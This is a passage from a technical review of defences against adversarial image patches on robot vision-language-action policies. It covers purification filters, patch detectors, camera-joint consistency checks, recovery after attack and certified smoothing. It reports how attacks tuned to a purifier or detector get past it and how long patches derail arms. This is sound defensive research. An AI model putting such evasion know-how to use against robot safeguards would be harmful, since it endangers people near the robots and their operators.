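Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested JPEG compression, bit-depth reduction and random noise as filters against DURA, an attack that uses a diffusion model to make patches look like natural pictures. With JPEG at quality 10, the strongest compression they tried, 90 per cent of OpenVLA rollouts and 100 per cent of π0-FAST rollouts still failed. With the other two filters, the failure rate was 98 to 100 per cent at every strength. With no patch and no filter, OpenVLA failed in about 23 per cent of rollouts and π0-FAST in about 14 per cent.

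Han and colleagues also counted how often the patches made the robot perform the attacker's chosen action, such as standing still. Strong compression and reducing colour to three bits lowered this rate the most, mainly on OpenVLA, but rarely enabled the robot to complete its task. The filters may have weakened the attacker's control over the arm while leaving the policy's actions too inaccurate to complete the task. Such strong compression could also have caused some of the failures itself.

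Milder filters were just as ineffective against the partially observable patches described earlier. Wang, Han and colleagues applied each filter to the patched image before OpenVLA received it. Averaged over the four LIBERO suites, the failure rate was 81.0 per cent without a defence, 79.2 per cent with JPEG compression at quality 60 and 80.2 per cent with a Gaussian blur of radius 2.

The failure rates are high because a patch about 40 pixels wide can contain large, high-contrast shapes, which neither a small blur nor moderate rounding removes. Neither study reports the benign failure rate with a filter on, or describes an attack tuned to the filters, but the high failure rates are enough to reject these settings as protection against such patches. This conclusion does not extend to small whole-image perturbations, because rounding can erase much of a change of 8/255.

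### Diffusion purification

A diffusion purifier first buries the perturbation in random noise, then uses an image-generating network to remove the noise. For an attacked image $x+\delta$, the first step is

$$x' = \sqrt{s}\,(x+\delta) + \sqrt{1-s}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $s$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image remains. The picture and the perturbation shrink by the same factor, but the perturbation is weaker, so the noise hides it first. The network then removes the noise over one or more rounds. It learned from clean images, so it tends to fill in what a clean image would contain.

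Choosing $s$ is difficult because too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much hides details, which the network then replaces with plausible ones. These may not be accurate enough for a robot. If the network redraws a drawer handle a few pixels out of place, the image looks normal but the gripper may miss the handle. Fresh noise for each image can also make the handle shift slightly between images.

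*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of detail outside robotics, on a vision-language model that answers questions about text in photographs. A purifier called DC-4 lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 4.0 percentage points when it processed them at full resolution in overlapping tiles. Shrinking each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels first, as the original version of the purifier does, raised the loss to 35.7 points. A robot that has to read a label to choose between two tins could make similar errors. The resizing matters less if the policy already works with 224-pixel images, but the purifier can still blur or redraw the label.

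The loss of 4.0 points also depended on purifying every photograph 20 times and taking a majority vote over the answers. When the scores from four purified copies were averaged instead, the loss was 10.8 points. A robot has little time to purify each image 20 times, and averaging its actions could blend two valid plans, such as the two routes round the T-shaped block, into one that fails.

Purifying one copy of a web page took between 0.29 and 45.57 seconds, depending on the method. The fastest time was for a page shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, which is close to the size of a robot's image. An OpenVLA-OFT policy that executes actions in chunks of eight, at 20 actions a second, needs a new chunk every 0.4 seconds. At 0.29 seconds each, purifying its two camera images one after the other would take 0.58 seconds before the policy starts to compute an action.

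Dai and colleagues propose a faster method that smooths the image to weaken the perturbation, then restores sharp detail with a super-resolution diffusion model. They report an average 44-fold speed-up over existing diffusion defences in tests on image classifiers. The restored edges are still partly a guess, so a robot using this method would need the same test of its benign failure rate.

### Finding and filling in a patch

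To defend against a patch, a purifier can change just the suspicious part of the image. Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS) smooths areas where brightness changes unusually sharply. Jedi reconstructs areas with high entropy, meaning that their pixel values are unusually hard to predict. ARMOR masks areas that attract abnormal attention in a vision transformer.

Such methods can misidentify a patterned cloth or a printed label as a patch and erase something the robot needs. Even if they locate the patch, they can't recover an object that it hides. A generative model might fill the area with an empty tabletop, and nothing in the image would then indicate to the policy that an object was missing. Searching for sharp edges takes little computing time, but filling the area with a diffusion model causes the delays described above.

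*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) compares how well these three methods tell attacked frames from clean ones. It reports AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked frame as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On OpenVLA, Jedi averaged 0.93 to 0.98 across seven kinds of optimised patch, while LGS ranged from 0.38 to 0.93. When the attack was instead a picture of a second robot arm, all three methods scored about 0.5, because the arm has no strange texture. A natural-looking DURA patch might be hard to detect for the same reason.

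That comparison covered only detection on separate frames. To test the repair too, an evaluator would run the robot once with the filled-in images and once with the patch area filled from the true, unpatched scene. The difference in failure rates would show how many failures come from poor filling.

### Attacks tuned to the purifier

Lin and colleagues also tested purifiers against attackers who knew about them. Their web agent, again not a robot, looks at a shop page with five products and picks the one the user asked for. The attacker changes the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255 to make the agent pick it. The first attack did not account for the defence, and the second optimised the perturbation through the defence for 60 steps on each of 60 pages. All figures are percentages, except the loss on clean pages, which is in percentage points.

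| Defence for the web agent | Accuracy lost on clean pages | Accuracy, attacker unaware | Accuracy, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 3.4 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| DC-4 purifier | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| DC-4 with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |

JPEG lost most of its apparent protection once the attacker took it into account. The diffusion purifiers kept more of theirs, but a better attack might reduce it further, because 60 steps may not have been enough to find a perturbation that worked despite fresh noise in every copy.

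An attacker doesn't need to know the exact setting of a filter. In the test on photographs of text, with changes of up to 8/255, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9 per cent accuracy against perturbations prepared for qualities 60 to 95. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities 10 to 95 lowered this to 57.1 per cent. A robot evaluation will overstate the filter's protection in the same way if it tests an unusually low JPEG quality against an attack prepared only for normal qualities.

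Lin and colleagues compared defences at settings that reduced accuracy on clean inputs by about the same amount. A robotics test could similarly adjust each purifier until the benign failure rates match, then compare the failure rates under attack. Otherwise, a purifier can appear safer simply because its designer accepted more failures in normal use.

Some purifiers are designed to limit the loss of clean accuracy by purifying most heavily where an attack seems likely. On the shop pages, this gave no more robustness than a fixed amount of noise that reduced clean accuracy equally. One such purifier, SSNI, estimates how much noise each image needs, but its estimate barely changed when smooth, clearly visible perturbations were present. Purifying only the product photographs reduced clean accuracy almost as much as purifying the whole page. On a robot, the equivalent of the photographs is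 probably the area around the gripper and the object, where errors also matter most.

Purification did better in *Keep It Real*, a study of image classifiers by Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025). They attacked compression methods based on neural networks, some of which they could adjust to make the pictures more or less realistic. A realistic method replaces lost detail with plausible new texture, such as leaves on a tree, instead of leaving a smooth or blocky area. Under adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255 on ImageNet, a standard classifier's accuracy was 0.24 per cent when images were first compressed with JPEG. With a learned method called CRDR, accuracy was 8.6 per cent at low realism and 21.2 per cent at high realism.

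Räber and colleagues argue that realism itself makes the attack harder and that gradient masking does not explain the gain. The methods are also deterministic, so the attacker doesn't face fresh noise. But 21 per cent accuracy still leaves most images misclassified, and most of the attacks used only ten steps. On a vision transformer, a common encoder in VLAs, the realistic version of CRDR kept only 14.9 per cent accuracy.

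Realism may help a classifier but harm a robot. A classifier still labels a tree correctly when some of its leaves are invented, but an invented edge can change where the gripper goes. A closed-loop test of low- and high-realism settings, with and without an attack, would show which effect is larger.

### When the patch is gone

If a purifier starts working two seconds into an attack, or someone removes the patch, the camera images are clean again, but the arm and the objects are no longer where they would have been without the attack. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often the policy can still finish the task in *Beyond Patch Removal*.

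They attacked OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with EDPA, the encoder attack from the previous section, using patches that covered about 5 per cent of both camera views. With the patch in place throughout, the failure rate rose from 9 to 91 per cent on LIBERO-Long and from 6 to 80 per cent on LIBERO-Goal. To separate the lasting damage from the direct effect of the patch, they did the following:

1. They ran the policy with the patch and found the point at which it began to alter the actions more than a random patch normally would, at two queries in a row.
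2. They saved the state of the simulation at that point and again one, two and five action chunks later. Each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds.
3. They restored each saved state, removed the patch and let the same policy continue for the rest of the normal time limit.

They repeated this with three other disturbances for comparison. The first was a random patch of the same size and in the same place as the optimised patch. The other two used no patch and added errors directly to the robot's actions, as large as those the optimised patch had caused. One changed the direction of the error at every chunk, and the other kept a single random direction for the whole rollout. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that succeeded after the disturbance stopped.

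| Suite and chunks after onset | Optimised patch | Random patch | Errors in changing directions | Errors in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 0 | 77.9 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 92.2 |
| Long, 1 | 70.7 | 93.3 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| Long, 2 | 64.9 | 94.6 | 93.2 | 94.6 |
| Long, 5 | 36.2 | 95.7 | 89.9 | 87.0 |
| Goal, 0 | 96.8 | 100 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Goal, 1 | 93.5 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 96.7 |
| Goal, 2 | 75.0 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 92.4 |
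| Goal, 5 | 39.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 85.4 |

After two seconds of attack, only about four in ten rollouts could recover on either suite. Every matched rollout without a disturbance succeeded, so the remaining time was long enough for a robot that hadn't been pushed off course. The comparison with one-directional errors gave a gap of 50.7 percentage points on Long (95 per cent confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The gap was positive on all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks, so a few unusual tasks do not explain it.

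The controls rule out some obvious explanations. Covering part of the view and adding equally large errors in random directions both did little lasting harm. The optimised patch tended to push the actions in the same direction from one chunk to the next, but the control designed to push in a single direction was far less harmful. Wu and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Perhaps the patch pushes the arm in directions that are especially bad for the task and that a random choice would usually miss. Replaying the errors from one attacked rollout in another rollout without the patch would test part of this idea.

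The original OpenVLA, which chooses one action at a time, showed a similar effect on LIBERO-Long. After a comparable two seconds, about 3 per cent of rollouts recovered from the optimised patch, compared with 42.4 per cent from the random one. This comparison used just 33 rollouts and lacked the two action-error controls.

Restoring a simulation accurately was difficult because the standard LIBERO snapshot omits the gripper's internal command, the camera and joint observation at the moment of saving, and some settings for placing and drawing the furniture. Leaving out the gripper command could change the first action after restoring by 0.148 on the normalised scale. Before comparing conditions, Wu and colleagues checked that a restored rollout repeated the original actions exactly and ended at the same step with the same result. Other recovery tests that use saved states should include this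 check.

No object left the workspace, and every failed rollout failed by running out of time. The scene was probably still usable in many cases, and a longer time limit might have allowed more recoveries. Having the robot return to its starting pose after an attack and begin again might also save some tasks. But a physical robot can spill a drink or break a glass in two seconds, and returning to the starting pose would not undo that damage.

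### How soon a defence has to act

Wu and colleagues also trained a recovery adapter, a small add-on to the policy, to act correctly with a patch still in view. They took its training examples from attacked rollouts that the original policy could complete if the patch disappeared but not if it stayed. For each state, the adapter received the patched images and learned to produce the action that the original policy would choose from clean ones. The adapter doesn't detect attacks, so the researchers switched it on at a fixed time.

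The table gives success rates, in per cent, from tests in which new patches stayed in view. "Pasted patches" means ordinary adversarial fine-tuning on demonstration images with patches added.

| Training | Long, after 0.4 s | Long, after 2 s | Goal, after 0.4 s | Goal, after 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| Changes to colour and lighting | 7.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
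| Pasted patches | 48.7 | 21.8 | 85.7 | 45.2 |
| Recovery adapter | 47.4 | 20.5 | 88.1 | 39.3 |

The adapter was no better overall than fine-tuning on pasted patches, and the researchers claim no advantage for it. Waiting an extra 1.6 seconds lowered the success rates of both methods by far more than the difference between them. The trials covered only 26 starting states on Long and 28 on Goal, all chosen because the original policy could recover from them without the patch, so the results overstate how often the adapter would succeed after an arbitrary attack. On the benign test of 30 rollouts, the adapter matched the undefended policy's success rate on Long and was slightly higher on Goal.

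A detector may intervene only after an attack has begun to alter the robot's actions, a delay that a purifier avoids by cleaning every image from the start. A detector that finds every attack after two seconds may prevent fewer failures than one that misses a tenth of them but catches the rest within half a second. The evaluator should therefore measure the time from the first altered action to the intervention, and the failure rate at several such delays.

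### Checking the camera against the joints

A patch can alter the camera image but not the readings from the robot's joint sensors. The defence by Wang, Li and Xu uses these readings, known as *proprioception*, to work out where the arm should appear in the image, and raises an alarm if the policy's image encoder places it elsewhere. They got the idea from observing that some patches produced encoder features like those of a second robot, while others suppressed the features of the real one.

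From the joint angles, the robot's dimensions and the camera's position, the defence calculates which tiles of the image contain the wrist and gripper. It then compares the encoder's output for every tile with typical outputs for robot and background, learned from 1,000 clean frames per suite. The result is a set of weights $p_k$ that add up to 1 and show where the encoder places the robot. The mismatch score is

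$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k p_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from tile $k$ to the nearest tile that should contain the robot. If 80 per cent of the weight lies on the real arm and 20 per cent on a patch ten tiles away, the score is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 10^2}$, or about 4.5 tiles.

If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the defence finds the pixels outside the robot's expected area that contribute most to the mismatch. It then blocks the corresponding tiles from the encoder's attention, one at a time, until $D$ falls below the threshold or the defence reaches a limit. The policy continues with the remaining tiles, so an alarm doesn't stop the robot. Responding to an alarm takes extra time, because finding the pixels requires 16 gradient calculations and each blocked tile requires another run of the encoder.

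Wang, Li and Xu ran 100 rollouts per suite. The table gives failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites, for the attacks they used on both policies.

| Attack | OpenVLA, undefended | OpenVLA, defended | π0, undefended | π0, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| VLA-Hijack | 98 | 38 | 79 | 11 |
| UPA-RFAS | 100 | 37 | 24 | 9 |
| EDPA | 100 | 38 | 19 | 8 |
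| Second robot arm | 96 | 40 | 55 | 17 |

On average, the defence removed most of the additional failures without raising the benign failure rate. However, the researchers describe the trials as ones "with adversarial attacks detected by our VPC detector", which could mean that the detector was running in every trial or that the results leave out attacks it missed. On LIBERO-Long, it flagged about 92 per cent of attacked OpenVLA frames. If the results left out 8 per cent of rollouts because the detector missed the attack completely, and all of those rollouts failed, the true failure rate under EDPA on LIBERO-Long would be about 59 per cent instead of the reported 55. Complete misses are probably rarer than that, because a patch stays in view for many frames.

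The attacker in these trials did not tune the patches to evade the detector. The researchers tested such tuning separately on OpenVLA and LIBERO-Spatial, by adding a penalty for high mismatch scores to one existing attack. A weak penalty left the patch easy to detect, and a strong one made it little more harmful than random noise. This result is encouraging but covers only one attack on one suite. A stronger test would search for the most harmful patch whose score stays just below the threshold. Such a patch might make the policy misjudge the bowl while leaving the robot's features unchanged. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that attacks on object perception could escape their defence. An attacker might also try to make the defence block the tiles that contain the bowl.

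The paper also tests the defence on a physical WidowX arm, with 20 trials per condition. The robot failed once with neither a patch nor the defence, 15 times with a patch and no defence, and four times with both. The detector flagged all 20 attacks. The paper does not report how often the physical robot fails when the defence is on and there is no patch.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that sounds tiny for a single image can disrupt many rollouts. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean frames and the robot stops at the first alarm. Over 200 frames, with independent alarms, the share of benign rollouts it interrupts is

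$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

An 18 per cent interruption rate would be unacceptable in many workplaces. To keep it to 1 per cent, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one frame in 20,000. The frame-level comparison by Wang, Li and Xu used 280 clean frames per suite, far too few to measure a rate that low.

Their own detector wrongly flagged an average of 1.7 per cent of clean OpenVLA frames. At that rate, about 97 per cent of 200-frame rollouts would contain at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. The detector would be useless on a robot that stopped at every alarm, but this robot carried on with a few tiles blocked, so the benign failure rate stayed at 32 per cent.

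False alarms often have a lasting cause, such as a reflection or a knocked camera, which makes them cluster like the policy errors discussed earlier. If they come in runs of 20 frames, a per-frame rate of 0.1 per cent would interrupt only about 1 per cent of rollouts, but a 20-frame alarm is also harder for the robot to ignore. The evaluator should therefore count interrupted rollouts directly. The count should include rollouts with new lighting and slight camera movements, since the detector by Wang, Li and Xu also responds when the camera has turned by a few degrees.

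Requiring three alarms in a row before intervening would remove nearly all isolated false alarms. But a policy that executes actions in chunks would by then have executed two chunks based on attacked images. In the LIBERO-Long tests by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of rollouts could still recover at that point, compared with 78 per cent when the patch first took effect.

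## Randomised smoothing and certified defences

A purifier or detector that stops every attack in a test may still fail against an untested one. A certificate rules out such failures for all attacks within a stated budget. For large image networks, the main way to get a certificate is randomised smoothing, in which the defender runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common prediction.

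### The certified radius

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calculates how large a perturbation this vote can withstand. The size of a perturbation $\delta$ is its *L2 norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Each colour value is on a scale from 0 to 1 and gets its own random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.

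Suppose the network gives noisy copies of an image the label A with probability at least $p_A$, which is above one half. The argument then has four steps:

1. An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap.
2. Nobody knows exactly which images the network labels A, so the defender assumes the worst arrangement that fits $p_A$. This is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all the A images on the side that the attacker moves away from.
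3. With that boundary, the shift lowers the probability of A to $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right)$. Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.
4. Label A still wins the vote if this probability is above one half, which is true whenever

$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

$R$ is the *certified radius*. The proof makes no assumptions about how the network works, so it also applies to a VLA with billions of weights. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from $p_A$ alone.

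With noise of 0.25 and a $p_A$ of at least 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.32. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all of them, each can move by

$$\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0008$$

or about 0.2 of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation that uses a full budget of 8/255 on every value has an L2 norm of about 12, which is 38 times the radius.

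Patches exceed the certified radius by even more. Changing a single pixel from black to white has a norm of 1.7, five times the radius. A patch that covers 5 per cent of the image and changes each value by half its range has a norm of about 43. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all got the same label, certifying against that patch would need noise with a standard deviation about 11 times the full range from black to white. That much noise would hide the image, so this kind of smoothing can't certify a policy against an unrestricted patch.

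Stronger noise increases the radius but also hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify the noisy copies. Even so, with no attack, the accuracy of their ImageNet classifiers fell from 67 per cent at a noise level of 0.25 to 57 per cent at 0.5 and 44 per cent at 1.0. On a robot, the equivalent loss would appear as a higher benign failure rate.

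### The number of noisy copies

A defender can only estimate $p_A$, by running the network on $n$ noisy copies of the image and calculating a cautious lower bound. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and allowed at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. Certifying each ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions a second, running the same number of copies would take more than four and a half hours for one action.

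Finding the most common label without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, the ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, but it abstained on 12 per cent of photographs because no label was clearly ahead. A robot in the middle of a task still has to do something, so its designer must choose a fallback such as stopping or repeating the last action. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force frequent abstentions with a perturbation just inside the certified radius. The attacked failure rate should therefore include every rollout that fails because of the fallback.

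Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that certification can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies with little loss. The formula for the radius shows why extra copies add so little. Even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius that a defender can certify with 99.9 per cent confidence is

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(0.001^{1/n}\right)$$

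The largest possible radius is about $1.5\sigma$ for 100 copies, $2.5\sigma$ for 1,000 and $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000, so using 1,000 times as many copies increases it only about two and a half times. But even 100 copies would take OpenVLA about 17 seconds per action, unless it could process them in parallel.

Seferis and colleagues also explain how to count votes when a model produces text. For a robot with a short list of commands, such as "base-forward" and "gripper-open", each command counts as a class. A second model can correct typing errors or group answers that mean the same thing. The researchers tested the approach on vision-language models, using images designed to make the models give harmful answers, so their results do not show how well a robot would complete its tasks.

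### Smoothing continuous actions

Most robot arms need several numbers for each movement, which makes voting harder. A policy that divides each number's range into 256 bins can take a separate vote on each number, but the votes may split evenly if the right value lies near the boundary between two bins. The smoothed policy then has no certified action, although either bin would move the arm to almost the same place.

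An average avoids this problem but gives a weak guarantee. For an action value scaled to run from 0 to 1, let $m$ be its average over the noisy copies. The same worst-case argument limits the average under attack to the range

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(m) \pm \|\delta\|_2/\sigma\right)$$

If the average action is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the perturbation has a norm of 0.32, the limits are 0.1 and 0.9. The attacker might therefore move the action across most of its range.

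The median gives a much tighter guarantee if the noisy copies produce similar actions. With the same noise and perturbation, the median under attack must stay between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values produced by noisy copies of the clean image. If those percentiles are 2 mm apart, the attack can move the median by at most 2 mm.

Neither method works well when the noisy copies lead to different plans. An average may fit none of them, as in the earlier example of the T-shaped block. A median usually falls within the more common plan, but if the copies split almost evenly, a tiny perturbation can switch it to the other. Taking the median of each number separately can also combine the sideways movement from one plan with the forward movement from another. The policy could instead choose one whole action from the more common plan, but the guarantee for medians would not cover that choice.

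Kalra and colleagues tested averaging on behaviour cloning in the first version of their study (February 2025). They averaged the actions from 100 noisy copies, with noise of 0.1 on Lift and 0.05 on Push-T, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and a budget of 16/256. The table gives failure rates in per cent, first without and then with smoothing.

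| Policy | Lift, no attack | Lift, PGD | Push-T, no attack | Push-T, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla BC | 0 → 0 | 52 → 48 | 26 → 26 | 92 → 92 |
| LSTM-GMM | 0 → 7 | 100 → 100 | 34 → 46 | 100 → 100 |
| IBC | 5 → 20 | 79 → 50 | 32 → 33 | 62 → 50 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 → 0 | 75 → 2 | 12 → 16 | 77 → 76 |
| VQ-BET | 0 → 0 | 92 → 34 | 28 → 29 | 90 → 90 |

On Lift, smoothing prevented nearly all of Diffusion Policy's failures under attack without hurting its performance in normal use. On Push-T, it helped only IBC. Kalra and colleagues suggest that averaging blends the different ways to push the block. This may be part of the reason, but blending should also cause failures without an attack, and Diffusion Policy's failure rate without one rose by only four points. Smoothing didn't help Vanilla BC either, even though it has only one action for each image. The weaker noise on Push-T, or the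 task's smaller tolerance for error, could explain the poor results there equally well.

None of these gains came with a useful certificate. A perturbation of 16/256 on every value of one 84-by-84 colour image has a norm of about 9. With noise of 0.1 and 100 copies, the largest radius a vote could certify is 0.15, about 60 times smaller. The account of the test doesn't mention an attack that averaged its gradients over the noisy copies, and such an attack might have caused more failures.

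### Guarantees for a step, a reward and a task

A step certificate guarantees that no attack within the budget can change the action at one query, so it protects a whole rollout only if every query has one. Suppose that 99 per cent of queries have a certificate and the gaps are independent. The share of 50-query rollouts with no gap is then

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

The other 39 per cent of rollouts may well succeed, but the step certificates guarantee nothing after the first uncertified query. The defender would have to certify 99.9 per cent of queries to cover every step in 95 per cent of rollouts. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 0.1 per cent per query, there is up to a 5 per cent chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong.

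The alternative is to certify the total reward for an episode and let some actions change. For reinforcement-learning policies that score each available action, *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) certifies the actions along a trajectory and, separately, a lower bound on the total reward over a fixed number of steps. The tests covered two Atari games, highway driving and balancing a pole on a cart.

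Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved a reward bound that holds even if the attacker adapts during the episode. The policy adds fresh noise to each observation and runs once, so the defence causes almost no delay. The attacker has one L2 budget, $B$, for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

The attacker can use the whole perturbation budget at the moment of grasping or spread it over every step. Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover attacks spread over several steps, because the attacker can see how the robot responded to earlier noise and choose the next perturbation accordingly. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting in this way doesn't reduce the lowest possible bound, which is the same as for an attacker who uses the whole budget on one value of the first observation.

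If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the result is a bound on the attacked failure rate:

$$\text{attacked failure rate} \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q) + B/\sigma\right)$$

where $q$ is the failure rate of the noisy policy with no attack. If $q$ is 5 per cent, an attacker with a budget equal to $\sigma$ can raise it to at most 26 per cent, and one with twice that budget to at most 64 per cent. This is a guarantee about the average over starting states, so it doesn't tell the owner whether a particular rollout will succeed.

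A bound on a reward other than the pass-or-fail score may be a poor guide to task success. Suppose a robot earns a quarter of a point each for reaching, grasping, lifting and placing an object. A robot that always lifts the object but then drops it would average 0.75, so a guaranteed average of 0.75 does not guarantee any successes. An evaluator who wants to certify task success should therefore apply the bound to the pass-or-fail score.

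Kumar and colleagues tested their method on four tasks, including a single round of Pong, which the agent either wins or loses after about 100 steps. On Pong and the pole-balancing task, the guaranteed average reward under any attack within the budget was higher than the reward undefended agents obtained under one practical attack. The method also handled a task with continuous actions, in which a car must climb a hill, because the proof doesn't require any individual action to stay the same.

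The guarantee weakens as episodes get longer. An attacker who repeats a perturbation of the same size at every step uses the budget in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. If a budget of 0.25 is spread evenly over 200 colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value can change by only about a hundredth of one level on the 0 to 255 scale. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not extend well to a full game of Pong.

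Estimating $q$ takes many rollouts. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per setting, which would take OpenVLA more than four days at 37 seconds per episode. The evaluator can run these episodes before deployment, whereas step certificates require many runs of the network at every query.

### Certified radius and failures in path-finding

A large certified radius does not mean that a policy does its job well. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) trained four simulated robots to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking each other. Each robot sees the 25 squares around it and can wait or move in one of four directions. Some training methods included a term that rewards a larger certified radius. The table compares the average certified radius with the percentage of robots that failed to reach their goals, both without an attack and under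 the worst of 21 attacks and sensor faults.

| Training | Average certified radius | No attack | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.088 | 4.2 | 97.5 |
| Adversarial, then copied into a smoother policy | 0.207 | 42.5 | 99.2 |
| Adversarial | 0.139 | 3.3 | 40.8 |
| Adversarial, then smoothed on the policy's own rollouts | 0.141 | 5.0 | 22.5 |

The policy with the largest radius failed most often under the worst attack, and with no attack it failed ten times as often as the ordinary policy. According to Ahmed, this happened because the copy learned only from situations its teacher had encountered, then moved differently and reached unfamiliar ones. The policy in the last row learned to be smooth in the situations it reached itself.

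The radii in the table also apply to smoothed versions of the policies, which take a vote over noisy observations. Ahmed measured the failure rates without this vote. Adding it, with noise of 0.10, reduced benign success to about 65 per cent for every policy. An operator therefore has to choose between a certified policy that fails about 35 per cent of the time with no attack and a more reliable policy without a certificate.

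The certified radius was also too small to cover the attacks. Each observation contains 75 values, so a perturbation of 0.20 on each has a norm of up to 1.7, about 12 times the average radius in the last row. That policy's resistance to such attacks has been shown only by experiment, so a stronger attack could still defeat it.

### Certifying actions against patches

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng et al., 2026) uses masks instead of noise. In its threat model, the attacker can put anything inside one connected region of the image and move that region between queries, as long as it fits inside a square of known size. The masks overlap in a grid, so that every such region lies completely inside at least one of them. For example, masks 60 pixels wide and placed every 20 pixels can cover any patch up to 41 pixels wide.

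The idea comes from PatchCleanser, the classifier defence mentioned earlier, which checks whether labels agree when two masks cover parts of the image. CertVLA has to compare continuous actions, so it tests whether they are close enough:

1. Cover part of the image with a first mask and compute an action chunk, which becomes the candidate.
2. Keep the first mask in place, add each possible second mask in turn and compute the chunk again.
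3. If every new chunk is close enough to the candidate, execute the candidate and mark the query as certified. Otherwise, try another first mask.
4. If no first mask passes, execute the candidate that showed the least disagreement. The query is then uncertified, and so is the whole rollout.

One of the second masks must cover the patch completely, so the policy produces the same chunk with that mask as it would if the patch were absent. A candidate that passes must be within the tolerance of this chunk, so the attacker can't have moved it further than that. The defence works without identifying which mask covered the patch.

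To set the tolerance, Lu and colleagues ran the policy on clean episodes and measured how much each pair of masks normally changes the actions, since covering a bowl affects them more than covering an empty corner. They then set each pair's tolerance to the same multiple of its normal change, chosen so that at least a target share of new clean episodes would be certified. In the main experiments, that share was only 50 per cent. A higher share would require a looser tolerance and therefore a weaker guarantee.

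The distance between two chunks is an average over all their numbers, which can hide one large error. With eight actions of seven numbers each, a full-range error in one number adds at most 0.018 to the average. If the tolerance were 0.02, a certified chunk could still open the gripper for one action when it should stay closed. To interpret a certificate, the robot's owner would need the tolerance for each action value, in millimetres or degrees, and the tolerance curves described earlier.

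Certification also does not guarantee that a rollout completes its task. Lu and colleagues guarantee this only under a further assumption, *dual-mask rollout correctness*, that the robot succeeds whenever each chunk it executes is close enough to one computed with the patch covered. This is a strong assumption, because covering the patch may also cover the handle, and small permitted errors can add up over a rollout.

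They therefore distinguish three results for each rollout. *Defended success* means that the robot completes the task with the defence on. *Certification* means that every query passes the mask test. *Certified success* requires both. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The texture attacks change the surface of an object instead of adding a patch.

| Policy | Patch, defended success | Patch, certified success | Texture, defended success | Texture, certified success |
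|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned with masks | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

Every policy completed most of its tasks on average, but some individual results were poor. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0 succeeded in 82 per cent of rollouts with a patch, but only 36 per cent were certified successes. Under texture attacks on LIBERO-Long, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 37 and 40 per cent of rollouts.

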